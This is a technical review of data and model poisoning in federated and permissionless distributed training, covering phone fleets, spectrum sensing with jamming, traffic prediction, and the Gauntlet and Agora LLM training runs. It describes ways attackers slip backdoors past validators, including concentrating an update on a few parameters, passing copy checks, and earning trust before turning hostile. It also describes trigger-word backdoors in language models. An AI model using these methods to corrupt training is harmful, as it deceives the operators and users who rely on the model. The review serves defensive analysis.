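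Once Google discovers such a manufacturer, it can revoke the keys. That protects later training runs, but not a model that has already learned from the infected devices.

### Fake clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that real systems are "adequately protected against standard attack vectors and vulnerabilities such as Sybil attacks", and they didn't test fake clients. They argue that if an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, the operator should improve its attestation before using federated learning at all. They cite a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year.

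This is sensible advice, but it means that an operator without attestation can't rely on their conclusion. Even an operator with attestation may let in an attacker who has a leaked Android key, until Google revokes the key.

Botnets could help such an attacker even if the infected devices fail attestation. BADBOX 3.0 also rents out its victims' home internet connections (Zorz, 2026, *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet*). One service linked to the botnet advertised about 200,000 such connections, according to ThreatRoundup. An attacker could run thousands of fake clients in one place and route each through a different home, so that the server couldn't identify them by their network addresses.

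Suppose an attacker has broken into 1,000 phones in a pool of ten million, the supposed maximum of 0.01 percent. If the attacker also uses a stolen key to enrol 10,000 fake devices, its share rises to 0.11 percent. This wouldn't necessarily ruin the model, since norm bounding held up well at ten times that share. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that attacks on norm bounding became effective at 10 percent, which would require about 1.1 million fake devices.

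The conclusion may therefore hold for untargeted attacks on a very large pool even if the premise about fake clients is partly wrong. It is less certain for a pool the size of Portugal's, where the attacker would need only about 92,000 fake clients to reach the same share.

### Backdoors under practical conditions

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, because these affect every user and can go unnoticed for a long time. For example, an operator whose model is 80 percent accurate may never find out that it could have been 85 percent accurate without the attack.

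But a system that resists untargeted attacks may still be vulnerable to backdoors. In an appendix, they acknowledge that an attacker can plant a backdoor just by relabelling data, even against advanced defences, while the same method can't lower a model's overall accuracy even without defences. The paid crowd from the earlier keyboard example made up 0.1 percent of a pool of ten million, the share they consider realistic. Their results suggest that such a crowd couldn't make the keyboard noticeably worse, but don't show whether it could get the keyboard to suggest a particular bank.

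Chen and colleagues tested backdoors in March 2026 under what they consider practical conditions. They simulated 100 clients, and the server drew ten at random each round. The attacker controlled 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 percent of the clients, and the server used plain averaging with no defence against poisoning. The tasks involved photographs, handwriting, shopping records, hospital records, film reviews and news articles. Training lasted 2,000 rounds for the image tasks and 500 for the others.

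They ran each attack under ideal and practical conditions. In the ideal case, clients had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections. In the practical case, their data differed, slow devices did less training and some updates never arrived. (The handwriting data was uneven in both cases, because each client kept its own writers.)

Chen and colleagues also scored attacks differently, averaging a backdoor's success rate over the last 10 percent of rounds and measuring how much it varied. Many papers report the rate after the last round, which can be misleading if it fluctuates. For example, a backdoor that always works in half of the averaged rounds and never works in the others has an average of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 50 points. An operator releases only one version of a model, so this attacker would have an even chance of getting the backdoor into it.

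Under ideal conditions, several attacks worked almost perfectly on many of the datasets. Under practical conditions, the results depended much more on the attack and the data:

- On hospital records, an attack that used rare inputs worked consistently, while three others did much worse at every share.
- On shopping records, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients did well at one share but not at others. At the share where it worked, the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which an operator would notice.
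- On photographs, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still had high success rates. For photographs, however, some of these rates varied a lot from round to round.

A larger share of hostile clients didn't always help the attacker. Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier research substantially overestimates the danger, but that backdoors remain a real threat.

Their explanation is only partly convincing. They attribute the weaker results to differences between clients and to attackers not taking part in every round. But as they describe the set-up, the ideal and practical conditions differ only in how alike the clients are. If the server drew clients at random in both conditions, random selection can't explain the difference in results.

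The rules of the test may also explain why some attacks did badly. Chen and colleagues wanted to exclude attackers who enlarge their updates, since this often damages the model visibly, but model replacement, one of the weaker attacks, normally depends on enlarging them. They don't give the scaling factors they used, so it is hard to tell how much this affected the result. They also leave out the detailed results for untargeted attacks.

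The conditions are still far from those of a phone fleet. With 100 clients, a hostile share of 1% is a single client. The server selects it in about one round in ten, and it then makes up a tenth of that round. In a round of 300 phones, one hostile client makes up a three-hundredth. The smallest hostile share that Chen and colleagues tested is ten times the maximum that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning and 100 times their maximum for model poisoning.

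Shejwalkar and colleagues tested realistic shares of malicious clients against defences that need little computation, but they didn't test backdoors, which Chen and colleagues tested only with larger shares and no defences. The closest evidence on whether a backdoor would work in a fleet like Google's is the experiment by Panda and colleagues with 100,000 simulated devices, in which 2 percent of clients planted a backdoor despite norm bounding. That share is 20 times the realistic maximum for data poisoning, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

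### What the software offers

If simple defences are enough, it matters whether operators have them. Chen and colleagues read their survey of 14 platforms and simulators as a sign that industry has ignored research on poisoning. IBM's platform, Alibaba's FederatedScope and the open-source Flower are the only three that list an aggregation rule designed for hostile clients. All three offer Krum, and FederatedScope and Flower also offer Bulyan, a more elaborate rule.

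But 12 of the 14 platforms support differential privacy, which usually includes norm bounding, the defence that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend. Most of these platforms therefore probably already contain it, even though Chen and colleagues list no security guarantee for them. An operator still has to switch it on and choose a sensible limit.

The survey is also a poor guide to what large companies run. Google's entry is TensorFlow Federated, which Chen and colleagues classify as a simulator. They don't list secure aggregation among its features, although Google's deployed systems did use it. Chen and colleagues rely on the survey to argue that attackers can't count on secure aggregation to hide enlarged updates. Their argument may hold for many smaller operators, but not for the phone fleets most often cited as examples.

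### What a lack of known attacks would mean

Shejwalkar and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both argue from costs and simulations. Neither group describes a real case of someone poisoning a deployed federated model. A lack of publicly known attacks would not necessarily show that large deployments are robust.

The absence of publicly reported attacks is stronger evidence of robustness if successful attacks are likely to become public. If each successful attack had a 5 percent chance of being discovered and reported, there would be a 60 percent chance that ten attacks all remained secret. With a 50 percent chance of discovery and reporting for each attack, that figure would fall to 0.1 percent.

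An attack that ruined a widely used model would be hard to overlook, so a record with no reported incidents would be fairly good evidence that no ruined model had reached people's phones. It would be weaker evidence that no attack had ruined a model during training, because the operator might have discarded the model without telling anyone or blamed a software fault. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a detector can't distinguish faulty updates from deliberately harmful ones.

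The lack of reported attacks is very weak evidence that subtler ones haven't occurred. An operator that can't detect a three-point loss of accuracy won't report it. Tests may never include the rare phrase that triggers a backdoor, and if users do complain, an operator without a record of individual updates may be unable to trace the cause.

Even a complete record with no attacks wouldn't show that the defences had worked. Perhaps nobody tried to poison the models, because fraud was easier and paid better. Attackers could have more reason to try if federated models were used for decisions more valuable to them than predicting the next word in a text message.

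An operator could get better evidence about robustness by attacking its own system. It could try to teach the model a harmless invented phrase using a known number of its own phones, then publish how many phones it needed and whether its checks detected the attack.

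## Radio networks, where the measurements themselves can be falsified

In radio engineering, "open" usually refers to the interfaces between pieces of equipment, not to who may join. A radio access network (RAN) consists of the antennas, radios and base station equipment that connect phones to an operator, and traditionally one company supplies all of it. In an Open RAN, the parts connect through published, standard interfaces, so an operator can combine equipment from several companies.

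*Open Radio Access Network Security Considerations*, by the American security agencies NSA and CISA, lists the drawbacks of Open RAN, such as more interfaces to attack and vendors that release patches at different times. Liang and Zhang (2026) also find in *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* that open interfaces give attackers more points of entry. But an Open RAN doesn't let strangers contribute to training. NSA and CISA advise operators to admit only authorised devices to the links between radios and base stations.

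The pool of contributors is more open when the operator doesn't own the devices. ElectroSense, a volunteer network that monitors radio use, is the clearest case. Anyone can add a sensor through a web form, using a cheap radio receiver and a Raspberry Pi computer (Rajendran, Calvo-Palomino and colleagues, 2017, *Electrosense*). ElectroSense collects measurements centrally, but researchers have since used its sensors to study federated learning. Phones that measure the spectrum for a mobile operator are a weakly vetted pool, because each phone has a subscription but its owner controls it.

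### Learning which frequencies are idle

Regulators license many frequencies to users who transmit only part of the time. In spectrum sensing, other devices listen for the licensed transmitter and use the frequency while it is silent. The simplest method adds up the energy of N measurements y and compares the total with a threshold λ:

Σ y(t)² ≥ λ means "busy", and anything less means "idle"

For example, four measurements of background noise might be 0.1, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, with a total energy of 0.1. With a transmitter active, they might be 1.0, −0.9, 1.1 and −1.0, with a total energy of about 4. A threshold of 1 separates these cases, but the signal from a transmitter that is far away or behind a building may be barely stronger than the noise.

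Neural networks are more accurate than energy detection because they learn the patterns of real transmissions. *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (Pham, Dayaratne and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier comparison in which energy detection was about 60 percent accurate and a neural network was almost perfect. That network has only about 16,000 parameters and classifies several channels at once. In federated spectrum sensing, devices train such a network together without sharing their raw measurements, because signal strengths can reveal where a device is.

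Wasilewska, Bogucka and Poor (2023), in *Secure Federated Learning for Cognitive Radio Sensing*, describe three kinds of attacker. A selfish attacker reports "busy" to keep others off a frequency, another reports "idle" to cause interference, and a third mixes true and false reports to prevent agreement.

In federated learning, falsified measurements become training labels. Suppose a licensed user transmits 40 percent of the time. If an attacker gets the shared model to predict that the channel is always busy, honest devices never use it, and the attacker can have the idle 60 percent to itself. If the model instead predicts that the channel is always idle, honest devices may transmit at any time, including when the licensed user is transmitting, and cause interference.

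### Poisoning by jamming

An attacker can poison the model in these ways without joining the pool. It can transmit a signal while honest devices are measuring, and they will train on what they receive. This is data poisoning, even though the attacker controls none of the clients. Each device correctly passes attestation, and a proof that its update is short enough is also valid. Moving the training to trusted hardware wouldn't help, because the measurements are already false when they arrive.

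The idea of falsifying radio measurements predates its use against federated learning. Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks*, simulated one transmitter that senses the channel briefly at the start of each time slot. The adversary listens for the receiver's acknowledgements and learns to predict when a transmission would succeed. It then transmits only during the sensing period, which uses much less energy than jamming the message itself.

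Without an attack, the transmitter achieved 99 percent of the throughput of a perfect detector. When the adversary falsified live measurements, this fell to 3 percent. Retraining on falsified measurements did less damage, reducing it to 87 percent, but the damage persisted after the adversary stopped transmitting. In federated learning, it could also spread through the shared model to devices the adversary's transmissions never reached.

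In *Security and Privacy of 6G Federated Learning-enabled Dynamic Spectrum Sharing*, Vo, Dayaratne and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to federated sensing. They accept that attackers can rarely take over more than a small share of devices, but see jamming as a way around this limit. A barrage jammer spreads its power over many channels and resembles an untargeted attack, while a spot jammer concentrates on one channel. In a small four-channel simulation, both made a sensing model less precise. The article mainly surveys future threats and doesn't state how many devices took part in the simulation or what proportion the jammer reached.

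The proportion of devices a jammer corrupts depends on the area they are spread over. Vo and colleagues cite existing Wi-Fi jammers with ranges of 2 to 35 metres. At 35 metres, one jammer covers about 3,850 square metres, or 0.38 percent of a square kilometre. If devices are evenly spread, it corrupts 0.38 percent of them whether the square kilometre holds ten thousand devices or ten million. A larger pool therefore gives no protection if the extra devices are in the same area. But if the pool is spread over a city of 100 square kilometres, the same jammer reaches only 0.004 percent of the devices.

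The jammer can still do serious local damage that filtering updates at the server doesn't fully repair. Vo and colleagues point out that discarding updates from jammed devices also discards information the model could have learned from about those devices' surroundings. They suggest that devices check new measurements against the latest shared model, alone or with their neighbours. A genuine new transmitter would also fail this check at first, so devices would need a way to distinguish it from a jammer.

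A specialised detector might help. *FedJam* (2025) trains one on radio signals and network performance figures, and reports up to 15 percent higher detection accuracy than earlier methods. But the detector is itself trained by federated learning, so an attacker could try to poison it first.

Jamming can also interrupt training without corrupting any data. *Jamming Attacks on Decentralized Federated Learning in General Multi-Hop Wireless Networks* (2023) studies jammers that stop devices from exchanging their models. Its real-world example is the American 3.5 GHz band, where a sensing network protects radar from commercial users.

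### Sensing without an honest majority

In a 2025 study, Pham and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the 2024 article, examined hostile participants rather than jammers. They simulated 100 devices, from which the server drew ten at random in each of 100 rounds. They used two datasets, one of simulated mobile transmissions on 16 channels and one of real recordings on four.

With 30 hostile devices, the median and trimmed mean sometimes failed because hostile devices outnumbered honest ones in a round. By our calculation, this happens in about 3.9 percent of such rounds, so a run of 100 rounds has a 98 percent chance of at least one. The cause is the small number of devices per round, as the formula from Allouah and colleagues shows, although Pham and colleagues associate the problem with large pools.

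Their defence, SSVax, uses a small set of clean, labelled measurements to imitate the expected attack.

1. The server takes its clean measurements and falsifies the labels, for example by swapping "idle" and "busy".
2. It trains a copy of the shared model on them. The result is a sample of what a hostile update should look like, which Pham and colleagues call a vaccine.
3. It places a fixed marker at each vaccine and a movable one at the average of the clients' updates.
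4. It assigns each update to the nearest marker, moves the movable marker to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
5. It averages the updates in the movable marker's group and discards the rest.

Suppose three honest clients send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1, four hostile ones send −0.9, −1.0, −1.1 and −1.2, and the vaccine is −1.0. The movable marker starts at −0.19. All four hostile updates are closer to the vaccine than to the marker, so the server discards them and averages the three honest ones to get 0.97. The median of all seven updates would be −0.9.

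SSVax removed every hostile update and no honest ones when 30 percent of devices swapped all their labels on the 16-channel data. It did the same when 70 percent gave every channel the same label on the four-channel data. In both cases, accuracy was about as high as without an attack. The result on the 16-channel data also held with 500 devices.

Attacks on only some of the channels were harder to detect. The table shows the percentage of hostile updates that SSVax missed on the 16-channel data. Most of the misses came late in training.

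| Channels attacked | 10% of devices hostile | 30% hostile | 50% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 of 16 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 of 16 | 24 | 14 | 2 |
| 2 of 16 | 45 | 77 | 89 |
| 1 of 16 | 43 | 99 | 99 |

This is a serious weakness, because a selfish attacker may want only one channel. Pham and colleagues consider the 10 percent column more realistic. If SSVax misses 43 percent of those attackers and keeps all honest updates, about 5 percent of the updates the server averages still come from attackers.

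Another version groups updates by how accurately each client's model judges each channel in the clean data. When attackers targeted two channels, it caught every hostile update once the model had settled, after about 50 rounds. When they targeted one channel, some hostile updates got through early on. The server has to test every client's model, so this version needs more computation and, like the original, doesn't work if secure aggregation hides the updates.

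The results depend on several assumptions.

The server had 200 clean labelled examples. Pham and colleagues think an operator could get these by working with licensed users, which is more plausible than collecting clean examples of private typing.

The server also had to guess the type of attack, although two vaccines, one for swapped labels and one for fixed labels, caught a third attack with random labels. Pham and colleagues expect weaker results if the real attack and the imitation target different channels.

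The test split the data evenly among the devices, so it left out honest devices whose surroundings differ. A phone in a basement may detect nothing from a transmitter that a phone on the roof picks up clearly. The basement phone's honest update might then resemble a poisoned update that trains the model to treat the channel as idle.

Pham and colleagues left jammers to future work, although their training method may be vulnerable to them. Most measurements have no labels, so each device uses the shared model to guess the labels. It then relabels the highest-energy "idle" examples as "busy" and the lowest-energy "busy" examples as "idle". Without attackers, this method reached 98.4 percent accuracy on the 16-channel data. But a jammer that adds energy to an idle channel creates the kind of example that the device would relabel as busy.

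### Fake base stations in traffic prediction

Operators could also use federated learning to forecast demand. Each base station trains on its own traffic history, and the operator uses the shared model to plan capacity. The base stations normally belong to the operator, so the pool of contributors is neither open nor anonymous.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, assume that an attacker can add fake base stations anyway. Despite its name, their fake traffic injection attack (FTI) doesn't generate any traffic. Like Cao and Gong's MPAF, it drags the shared model θ toward a bad one, θ̂. Each fake station sends

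η θ̂ − (η − 1) θ

With η = 10, a shared parameter of 1.0 and a bad value of 0.2, the attack sends −7. It then adjusts η, supposedly to make the fakes hard to distinguish from real stations. But the adjustment checks only whether the fake model has moved further from the shared one, which always happens when η rises. As a result, η climbs toward 20 and the fakes become easier to spot.

The experiment used real traffic records from 100 areas of Milan, with fake stations amounting to 20 percent. The table shows the average forecasting error, which Zhang and colleagues capped at 100. GLID is their own countermeasure.

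| Aggregation rule | No attack | MPAF | FTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.211 | 100 | 100 |
| Median | 0.211 | 0.211 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.211 | 0.212 | 100 |
| Krum | 0.221 | 100 | 100 |
| FLTrust | 0.242 | 100 | 100 |
| GLID | 0.211 | 0.211 | 72.4 |

For each parameter, GLID discards values far from the average and gives more weight to those near it. It stopped MPAF and four other attacks, but under FTI the forecast error was still more than 300 times its normal level. Zhang and colleagues present this as a success because the error value is below 100, but a forecast that inaccurate would be useless to an operator.

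GLID's default rule has a flaw that could explain this. It is meant to discard values more than three standard deviations from the average, but extreme values also increase the standard deviation. If a share p of stations send the same false value and the rest nearly agree, the false value lies at most

√((1 − p) / p)

standard deviations from the average, however extreme it is. With 20 fakes and 100 real stations, this is about 2.2, so the rule would never discard them. It could do so only if fakes made up less than a tenth of the total. However, MPAF's fakes also agree with one another and GLID stopped them, so the tested version may have differed from the description.

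The median's collapse is even harder to explain. If 20 fake stations all send values below those of 100 real stations, the median still falls between the 40th and 41st lowest real values. Small shifts could add up over many rounds, but Zhang and colleagues don't show that this happened. With 10 percent fake stations, the median's error was only 0.258.

A follow-up by the same group, *Securing Distributed Network Digital Twin Systems Against Model Poisoning Attacks* (2024), reports the same pattern, with an error of 72.5 for GLID under FTI and 0.281 without an attack. It adds little independent evidence, because every average error in its main table, apart from the capped values and two other entries, is exactly 0.070 higher than in the first paper. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce such a uniform difference.

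An operator would also be unlikely to admit fake clients. Zhang and colleagues argue that fake clients are cheap to create, but the three tools they cite run Android on ordinary computers, so the tools imitate phones, not base stations. Criminals can build base stations that fool phones. *Securing 5G Bootstrapping* (2025) explains that this remains possible in 5G because a phone doesn't authenticate the station when it first connects. But an operator's training server can demand a certificate from each station. The attack is more plausible where access control is weak. For example, NSA and CISA warn that Open RAN specifications let operators protect the management link to a radio with a password instead of a certificate.

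### What a network operator can check

A mobile operator knows much more about its clients than the maker of a keyboard app does, and some of this knowledge could help it defend against poisoning.

| Check | What it makes harder | What it misses | Cost in anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber credentials | Creating thousands of fake clients | Hacked phones, purchased subscriptions and jammers | The operator can link contributions to a subscription |
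| Location | Running fakes in one place while claiming many | Attackers who are really there | The operator records where contributors are |
| Comparison with neighbours | False reports from single devices | A jammer that reaches all the neighbours | Devices must reveal fairly exact positions |
| Traffic analysis | Hiding malware on a client | Jammers, and malware that looks normal | The operator profiles each device's communications |
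| The operator's own transmission records | False lessons about its own frequencies | False lessons about other licensed users | Little, if the comparison covers a whole area |

Requiring subscriber credentials makes an attacker pay for each fake client. 5G phones encrypt their permanent identifier before sending it, which hides it from eavesdroppers but not from the operator. Anonymous tokens could keep the identifier from the training server, but if the same company runs the network and the server, it could still see which phone sent each token. A relay run by someone else would make linking tokens to phones harder.

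Location helps detect fake clients because a phone has to be within range of a base station. An attacker could disguise the internet addresses of 10,000 fake clients in one warehouse, but the mobile network would still detect 10,000 devices in one place. But keeping locations private was one of the reasons for using federated learning.

Comparing neighbouring sensors requires even more precise locations. In 2017, Rajendran and colleagues listed comparisons between sensors at the same site as future work for detecting forged data. ElectroSense lets volunteers blur their position on the public map by a few kilometres. That protects them, but anyone using only the map couldn't tell which sensors are close enough to compare. Against a jammer with a range of 35 metres, the operator would need some sensors inside that range and others just outside it, because sensors that are all inside will report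 the same false measurement.

Monitoring the devices themselves has a similar blind spot. Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2022), in *Studying the Robustness of Anti-adversarial Federated Learning Models Detecting Cyberattacks*, recorded about 75 kinds of internal activity, such as processor and memory use, on four ElectroSense sensors. Software that falsified measurements left traces in this activity. When it added random noise, for instance, the sensor requested more random numbers than usual. A jammed sensor would show no such trace, because its software would be working normally.

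*Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack* (2025) uses each device's network traffic to predict whether that device is hostile. The simulations covered only poisoning by a botnet, and the method requires the operator to build a security profile of every device.

Where the operator is also the licensed user, its own records are the most promising check. It knows when its base stations were transmitting, so it can test the shared model against those times without identifying any contributor. This could reveal poisoning that affects a single channel, whether it came from a phone sending false data or from a jammer, if the test includes measurements from the affected area. The operator can't do the same for a navy's radar unless the navy discloses when the radar was on.

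Some defences need no information about contributors. Sagduyu and colleagues had the transmitter deliberately make a few wrong decisions about when to send, which made the adversary's predictions less accurate. Under the attack on live measurements, this raised throughput from 3 to 76 percent. The defence works only against a jammer that learns from the transmitter's behaviour. It would not affect a jammer that transmits constantly, though such a jammer would be much easier to locate.

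## Judging contributions instead of contributors in training runs that anyone can join

In permissionless training, anyone may join without the organiser's approval, usually under a pseudonym. The organiser can't check participants' subscriptions or locations as a mobile operator can, so it has to judge the updates instead of the people who send them.

The participants, called peers, own or rent powerful computers and train a language model together over the internet, often for payment. As in federated learning, each peer trains a copy of a shared model and sends an update. But the training text is public, so peers don't need to hide their updates, and a validator (a participant that scores the others' work) can read every one. Honest peers' updates also resemble one another more than phones' updates do, because all peers train on the same kind of text. A run has dozens of peers instead of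 millions of phones, so each takes part often enough to build a record.

The small number of peers also gives a hostile peer a far larger share of each round than one phone has in a fleet. If a run combines 15 updates per round, a hostile peer supplies a fifteenth of them whenever the validator selects it.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring method called Gauntlet. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own tokens.

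1. Each peer trains the current model on text that must include a batch assigned to that peer for the round. Before a deadline, it uploads its update to its own cloud storage, where everyone can read it.
2. The validator runs quick checks on many peers. It looks for late or badly formatted uploads, and compares a few of each peer's parameters with its own to make sure that the peer has the current model.
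3. The validator picks a few peers at random and measures how much each one's update lowers the loss, the model's average error, on a random sample of text.
4. It repeats the measurement on the text assigned to that peer. An update should help most with the text that the peer trained on, so a peer whose update shows no such advantage may have copied someone else's.
5. It ranks the tested peers by their results on the random text and adjusts their running ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.
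6. It combines each peer's rating with its record on the copying test, selects the highest scorers for the round and posts the scores that determine everyone's pay.

All peers then download the selected updates and combine them in the same way, so the run needs no central server to do this.

In step 3, the validator calculates

score = L(w; D) − L(w + βΔ; D)

where w is the shared model, Δ is the peer's update, L is the loss on the sample D, and β scales the update down. A positive score means that the update helped. These scores fluctuate a lot from round to round, even for a peer that always does the same thing. Lidin and colleagues found the order of peers within a round more reliable, which is why they use ratings.

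The copying record, μ, changes each time the validator tests a peer:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) if the update helped more on the assigned text

μ ← γμ − (1 − γ) if it helped more on the random text

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the record changes. A failed quick check multiplies μ by 0.75. The peer's final score is its rating times μ.

### An example with three peers

Suppose peer A trains honestly and peer B copies A's update. Peer C behaved well at first but now sends updates that make the model worse. The numbers are invented, and γ is 0.9.

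| Peer | Loss reduction on assigned text | Loss reduction on random text | μ before | μ after | Rating | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 26 | 16.6 |
| B | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 25 | −0.3 |
| C | −0.010 | −0.009 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 22 | 7.7 |

If the round has room for two updates, the validator selects A and C. Although the test detected C's copying, C is still selected because its earlier good work counts toward its record. If C kept copying, its record would fall below zero after three more tests.

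The validator calculates payments by subtracting the lowest score from every score and squaring the results. A would receive 82 percent of the money and C 18 percent. Squaring is meant to discourage people from splitting their computers among many weak peers. One peer that scores 10 points above the lowest earns ten times as much as the combined earnings of ten peers that each score 1 point above it. Squaring doesn't deter an attacker who wants influence instead of money, because every selected update counts equally.

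The copying test works better against fake peers, since each one has to train on its own assigned text. But the test checks only which of the two results is larger, not by how much, so a peer could probably pass by copying another's update and adding a little training on its own text.

### From 1.2 billion to 72 billion parameters

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. The validators tested five peers in each round, and the 15 highest scorers contributed to the model. The trained model scored 51.0 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, the same as a conventionally trained model of similar size. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, it scored 71.4 percent and the conventionally trained model scored 71.9 percent.

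The run scaled all updates to the same length before averaging them. It then kept only the sign of each parameter's average and moved every parameter by the same small step. In the toy example with four honest updates of about 1 and a hostile −9, the scaled updates would be 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1. Their average is 0.6, so the parameter would move in the same direction as the honest updates.

This scaling matters because the loss test can't detect an enlarged update. The validator keeps only an update's signs during this test too, so multiplying the update by a million wouldn't change its score. Lidin and colleagues nevertheless expect badly scaled updates to score poorly.

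In a model with many parameters, a peer can still concentrate its update on a few of them. Suppose 14 honest peers each spread an update of length 1 evenly over 10,000 parameters, or 0.01 per parameter. Even if all their updates have the same sign, they add up to only 0.14 per parameter. A hostile peer that spreads an update of the same length over only 25 parameters contributes 0.2 to each and determines the sign of all 25. This example ignores the compression used in the real run.

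Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, then used Gauntlet while training a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. Each peer needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre processors. On average, 24.4 peers were active in each round and 16.9 contributed, with a limit of 20 contributors. In this run, they scaled updates relative to their median length.

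On MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent, slightly above Meta's LLaMA-2-70B (65.6) and K2 (65.5), a model of similar size trained in a data centre. On HellaSwag it scored 80.6 percent, below LLaMA-2-70B (84.3) and K2 (82.9). LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B is well behind the best models of 2026. But it shows that a few dozen pseudonymous peers can train a large, useful model.

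At least 70 network identifiers contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants because an identifier can change owners. But one person can hold several identifiers, so the number of people may have been smaller.

### Agora checks the software before admission

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach by the company Pluralis Research, which divided a model called Pluralis-8B into seven consecutive stages. Each contributor's machine held a copy of one stage and passed its results on to the next stage. Machines with the same stage regularly averaged part of their parameters.

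A service called the Authorizer controls which machines may join. It can check that a machine is powerful enough, that other machines can reach it and that it runs an unmodified copy of the official software. It also requires contributors to log in. An approved machine receives a short-lived signed credential, without which it cannot connect to other machines. Pluralis can exclude a machine by not renewing its credential.

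| | First Gauntlet run | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.2 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Tokens of training text | 100 to 200 billion (estimate) | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Outside contributors at a time | 15 | Up to 20 | About 60 |
| Minimum hardware | None | Eight B200 processors | One graphics card with 24 GB of memory |
| Main protection | Tests of updates | Tests of updates | Checks before admission |

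A total of 330 machines contributed to the 40-day run in May and June 2026. The run received requests to join from 612 internet addresses and admitted contributors from 208 of them. Most rejected requests came when the run was full.

Any member of the public with suitable hardware could apply to join the run, so Avraham and colleagues call it permissionless. It doesn't meet the stricter definition in this reference, because the organiser's software had to approve every machine. Pluralis also ran the first and last stages itself, and only its machines calculated the averages. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized".

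Gauntlet lets anyone register, but a validator decides whose work enters the model. Covenant-72B's hardware requirement also excluded far more people than Agora's did, so Agora may be more accessible in practice, even though it has a gatekeeper.

Agora's software check is important because the averaging weights each machine's parameters by the number of training examples the machine itself reports having processed. This is the same weakness as the false batch count in the toy example, unless Pluralis compares the reports with its own records. An unmodified client would report the true number. But unless secure hardware backs the check, as in phone attestation, the machine's owner could alter the software and have it identify itself as the original.

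### A backdoor that average loss doesn't reveal

A peer can train honestly on its assigned text and add a backdoor to the same update. Suppose the backdoor's trigger phrase occurs in one passage in a million, and the backdoor increases the loss on that passage by 10. The average loss then rises by 0.00001, while the honest update in the example lowered it by 0.008. The validator would have almost no chance of noticing this increase, and a random sample would rarely contain the phrase.

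*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this kind of attack in a simulation. Four participants each held one quarter of a language model with about one billion parameters and trained it on financial conversations. One of them was hostile and prepared a backdoor in advance, then added a tenth of it to its quarter of the model every 25 steps. The loss on test data hardly changed. When a harmful request contained the trigger word, the model answered 94 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent after training without an attack.

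Further safety training reduced the success rate only to about 60 percent, but it removed the backdoor when the attacker had added the whole backdoor at the start.

Ersoy and colleagues didn't test Gauntlet, where 14 other updates would dilute a backdoor. Their attacker had the advantage of being the only participant with its quarter of the model, so no honest copies diluted its backdoor.

Dilution doesn't always prevent a backdoor. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, simulated 16 participants that averaged their models with those of their neighbours. One attacker trained its model to refuse any request containing a secret word. In one setting, the worst-affected honest participant's model eventually refused 78 percent of such requests, compared with 5 percent without an attack. The backdoor barely showed in the first twelve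 rounds, so a validator that checked only those rounds would have missed it.

The CHORUS defence tests how a received model behaves instead of measuring its loss. The receiver shows the model a few example questions and answers, including a refusal of a question that contains an arbitrary unusual word, and then asks another question with that word. A model with a refusal backdoor follows the example and refuses much more readily than a clean model, even if the word isn't the attacker's trigger. Everyone who received the model runs this test, and the majority decides whether to reject it.

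A second test gets the model to produce refusals and measures how much more likely each one becomes after the model sees it as an example. A backdoored model has already memorised its refusal, so the example changes little. In the main experiment, the two tests missed 10 and 8 percent of the attacker's models when used alone, but together they missed none. Across all settings, CHORUS rejected at most 4.7 percent of honest models.

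A defender can use CHORUS without knowing the trigger, but must know that the attacker wants refusals. Detecting a backdoor that made the model recommend a particular bank would require a different test. The method also assumes that most of each participant's neighbours are honest.

### A peer that turns hostile later

Running ratings work well against incompetent or lazy peers, whose next update will probably be as bad as their last, but are less reliable against an attacker who does good work for weeks to earn trust. Gauntlet also pays the attacker for that work, which helps fund the attack.

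Suppose 30 peers are active and the validator tests five at random in each round. A trusted peer that turns hostile would contribute to five rounds on average before its first test, and one bad result might not exclude it. The validator also runs quick checks on all current contributors in every round, but a hostile update can pass them if it is on time, correctly formatted and based on the current model.

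Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad update can get in before a peer's score falls. Giving all updates the same length limits the damage that one such update can do to the whole model, but a backdoor can build up through several ordinary-looking updates that can each pass the loss test. The attacker's rating then never falls, so it has no reason to stop after a few rounds.

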